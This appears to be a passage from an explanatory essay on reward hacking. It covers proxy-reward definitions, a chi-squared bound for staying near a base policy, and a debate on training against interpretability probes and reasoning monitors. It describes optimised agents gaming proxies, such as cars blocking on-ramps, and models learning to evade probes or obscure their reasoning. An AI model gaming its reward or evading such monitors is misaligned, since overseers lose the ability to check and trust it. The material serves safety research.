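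Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict. A proxy counts as hackable if it ranks a single pair of policies in the wrong order, even if training would never move from one to the other. The definition also counts policies that do very well on the true goal but badly on the proxy, such as a dishwashing robot that solves climate change, although training on the proxy is unlikely to find them. Hackability therefore doesn't mean that a model will exploit the proxy. Skalse and colleagues recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a safe setting, then validating the policy before deployment. That validation requires some measure other than the reward.

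### What staying close to a reference policy guarantees

A less demanding approach is to require only that training not make the model worse. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from a base policy, such as the language model before reinforcement learning, and requires the proxy to correlate positively with the true reward on that policy's own behaviour. It defines reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the same definition and notes that it is less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues.

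In one of their simulations, a few automated cars help to regulate traffic among human drivers. The true goal is short commutes and the proxy is average speed. Under normal driving, higher average speed is correlated with shorter commutes. When the researchers optimised only the proxy, the automated cars blocked the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway sped up while the cars behind them waited indefinitely. Human drivers almost never do this, so the correlation under normal driving did not reveal this problem.

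Their theorem limits how bad such a result can be. Measure the gain in each reward over the base policy in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. Then

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)) / r

Here χ², the chi-squared divergence, measures how far the new policy's behaviour has moved from the base policy's. It is the average, over the situations and actions that occur under the new policy, of

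(frequency under the new policy / frequency under the base policy) − 1

The theorem requires that the new policy never does anything the base policy would never do. Otherwise it holds for any policy.

Suppose a model gives a certain kind of answer 10% of the time before training, and training changes only that rate. If the rate rises to 40%, χ² is 1, and if it rises to 70%, χ² is 4. Suppose also that r is 0.8, so √(1 − r²) is 0.6, and that the proxy has improved by 1 standard deviation.

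- With χ² = 1, the true gain is at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5.
- With χ² = 4, the bound is (1 − 1.2)/0.8 = −0.25, so the model may have become worse.

The proxy gain cannot exceed √χ². In the first case it equals √χ², so training changed only what the proxy rewards. In the second case it is half of √χ², so a large part of the change was in something the proxy doesn't measure. With r = 0.3, the proxy gain would have to be over 95% of √χ² for the theorem to guarantee any improvement.

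Laidlaw and colleagues turn the bound into a training objective, which is the proxy reward minus a penalty proportional to √χ². The right-hand side of the bound is zero for the base policy, so it is at least zero for the best policy under this objective. That policy's true reward therefore can't be lower than the base policy's. This rules out reward hacking as they define it but doesn't guarantee an improvement.

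The usual KL penalty has no such guarantee. For a chatbot that writes single responses, the two penalties differ mainly in how strongly they discourage unusual behaviour. If training makes a response 1,000 times as probable, its contribution to the KL penalty scales with the logarithm of 1,000, about 7, while its contribution to χ² scales with 1,000. For an agent that takes many steps, the usual penalty has another weakness, because it compares the probabilities of actions, and a small change in those can eventually lead to very different situations. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty of this type can guarantee a lower bound on the true gain in general.

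They compared the penalties in simulations. The table shows the median true reward, where higher is better. Traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Setting | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic measures | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
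| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

Any penalty was far better than none. The χ² penalty made a large difference to insulin dosing, but for the language model its advantage over KL was small compared with the variation between training runs. The "true" reward in the language model experiment came from a larger reward model, not human judgement. The results also use the best penalty weight for each method, which would be hard for a developer to find without measuring the true reward.

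The theorem has the same difficulty, because a developer needs to know r, and estimating it requires the true reward for a sample of the base policy's behaviour. If nobody can check the answers to some questions, the developer has to estimate r from questions with known answers, and r may be lower on the rest. A developer who overestimates r will use too weak a penalty and wrongly believe that the theorem's guarantee holds.

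The theorem holds for any policy, so it also applies to a held-out proxy. A developer can put that proxy's gain and r into the formula, whichever proxy the training used. But if training has moved the model far from the base policy, the guarantee disappears even for a held-out measure. The strong KL penalties that kept models honest in the lie-detector experiments may therefore also help keep held-out measures reliable.

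### The dispute over training on model internals

Probes are a tool of interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Researchers disagree about whether to use interpretability in training, because it provides some of the few checks that don't depend on what a model writes. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argues for studying the idea. The methods he covers include penalties on a probe's score, rewards based on probes, and edits to activations during training.

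He mainly argues that all training optimises an imperfect proxy. Developers train freely on behaviour but are wary of training on written reasoning, and he sees no fundamental reason to rule out training on a model's internals. Using internals may also make some goals easier to specify, such as good behaviour that doesn't depend on the model knowing it is in training. He doesn't know whether the leading developers should use such methods, and thinks research is the way to find out.

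The main objection to training on interpretability is that it is needed as the held-out test. In a comment that *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* reproduces, Bronson Schoen points out that a developer who trains on behaviour can still check the model's written reasoning, and then its internals. A developer who trains on the internals has nothing left to check, so the absence of bad behaviour may only mean that the internals have become misleading. *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, a forum discussion, includes a similar warning that the training pressure moves into parts of the model that nobody understands yet. Even Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* describes sycophancy as difficult to monitor without looking inside the model, which makes losing that test more serious.

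Schoen also worries about the burden of proof, because he expects companies to use any method that helps their products unless someone has already shown that it causes obfuscation. Nanda thinks that changing a leading developer's training system wouldn't be worth the trouble without a large benefit, but another commenter estimated that adding a probe would take a few days.

Nanda replies that interpretability includes many techniques, which may not all fail together. If linear probes stop working, non-linear ones may still work, and so may probes for other concepts. He also says it isn't settled whether interpretability is a useful test, since he doesn't trust any existing lie detector. If he is right, training on today's probes would lose less than the objection assumes, although it could still damage better tests developed later.

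Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* proposes to train with one set of techniques and test with another. That would answer the objection if the two sets failed in different cases, but different techniques can rely on the same labels or the same features of the model. Models trained specifically to evade probes have also evaded probes not used in that training. Goodfire says the tension is real and promises to investigate it, so the proposal is still a plan.

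Nanda is more worried about refitting a probe regularly during training, for example every 100 steps, than about keeping it fixed. Training then pushes against each new probe too, so eventually no probe of that type may work. After training against a fixed probe, he expects that a newly fitted one would probably work. A commenter replied that if the property can still be detected with a new linear probe after the model changes its representation once, the next change will probably be similar. The experiments on harmful requests support the commenter so far, because updating the probe was what reduced harmful compliance, and new probes still worked afterwards. But they covered only two fairly small models and one property.

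A third view is that the danger depends on what the probe captures. A model can easily change an incidental feature, but it can't easily hide or remove one it needs to do its work, so changing its behaviour may be the easier way to satisfy the probe. The strength of the incentive for bad behaviour also matters. Nanda makes the related point that a method only has to be harder to break than the desired behaviour is to learn.

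*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* cites some evidence for this from written reasoning. Kaufmann and colleagues trained models with separate rewards for the final output and the reasoning, and found that the reasoning became less useful for monitoring when the two rewards conflicted. This fits the difference between the probe experiments, where an undetected lie earned more than the truth but a false correction had no such advantage.

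Developers rarely know in advance which features a model needs or what its rewards encourage. They can't tell from a low reading on the probe after training whether they judged these correctly, so they still need a held-out test.

An experiment could test how well measures kept out of training still detect a bias after a model is trained against another measure of it. A researcher would take several ways of detecting the same bias, train a model against one of them, and record how much rarer the bias became and how often the other methods detected what remained. The researcher would need questions with known answers, because otherwise a fall in every reading could mean that the bias had gone or that all the methods had stopped detecting it.
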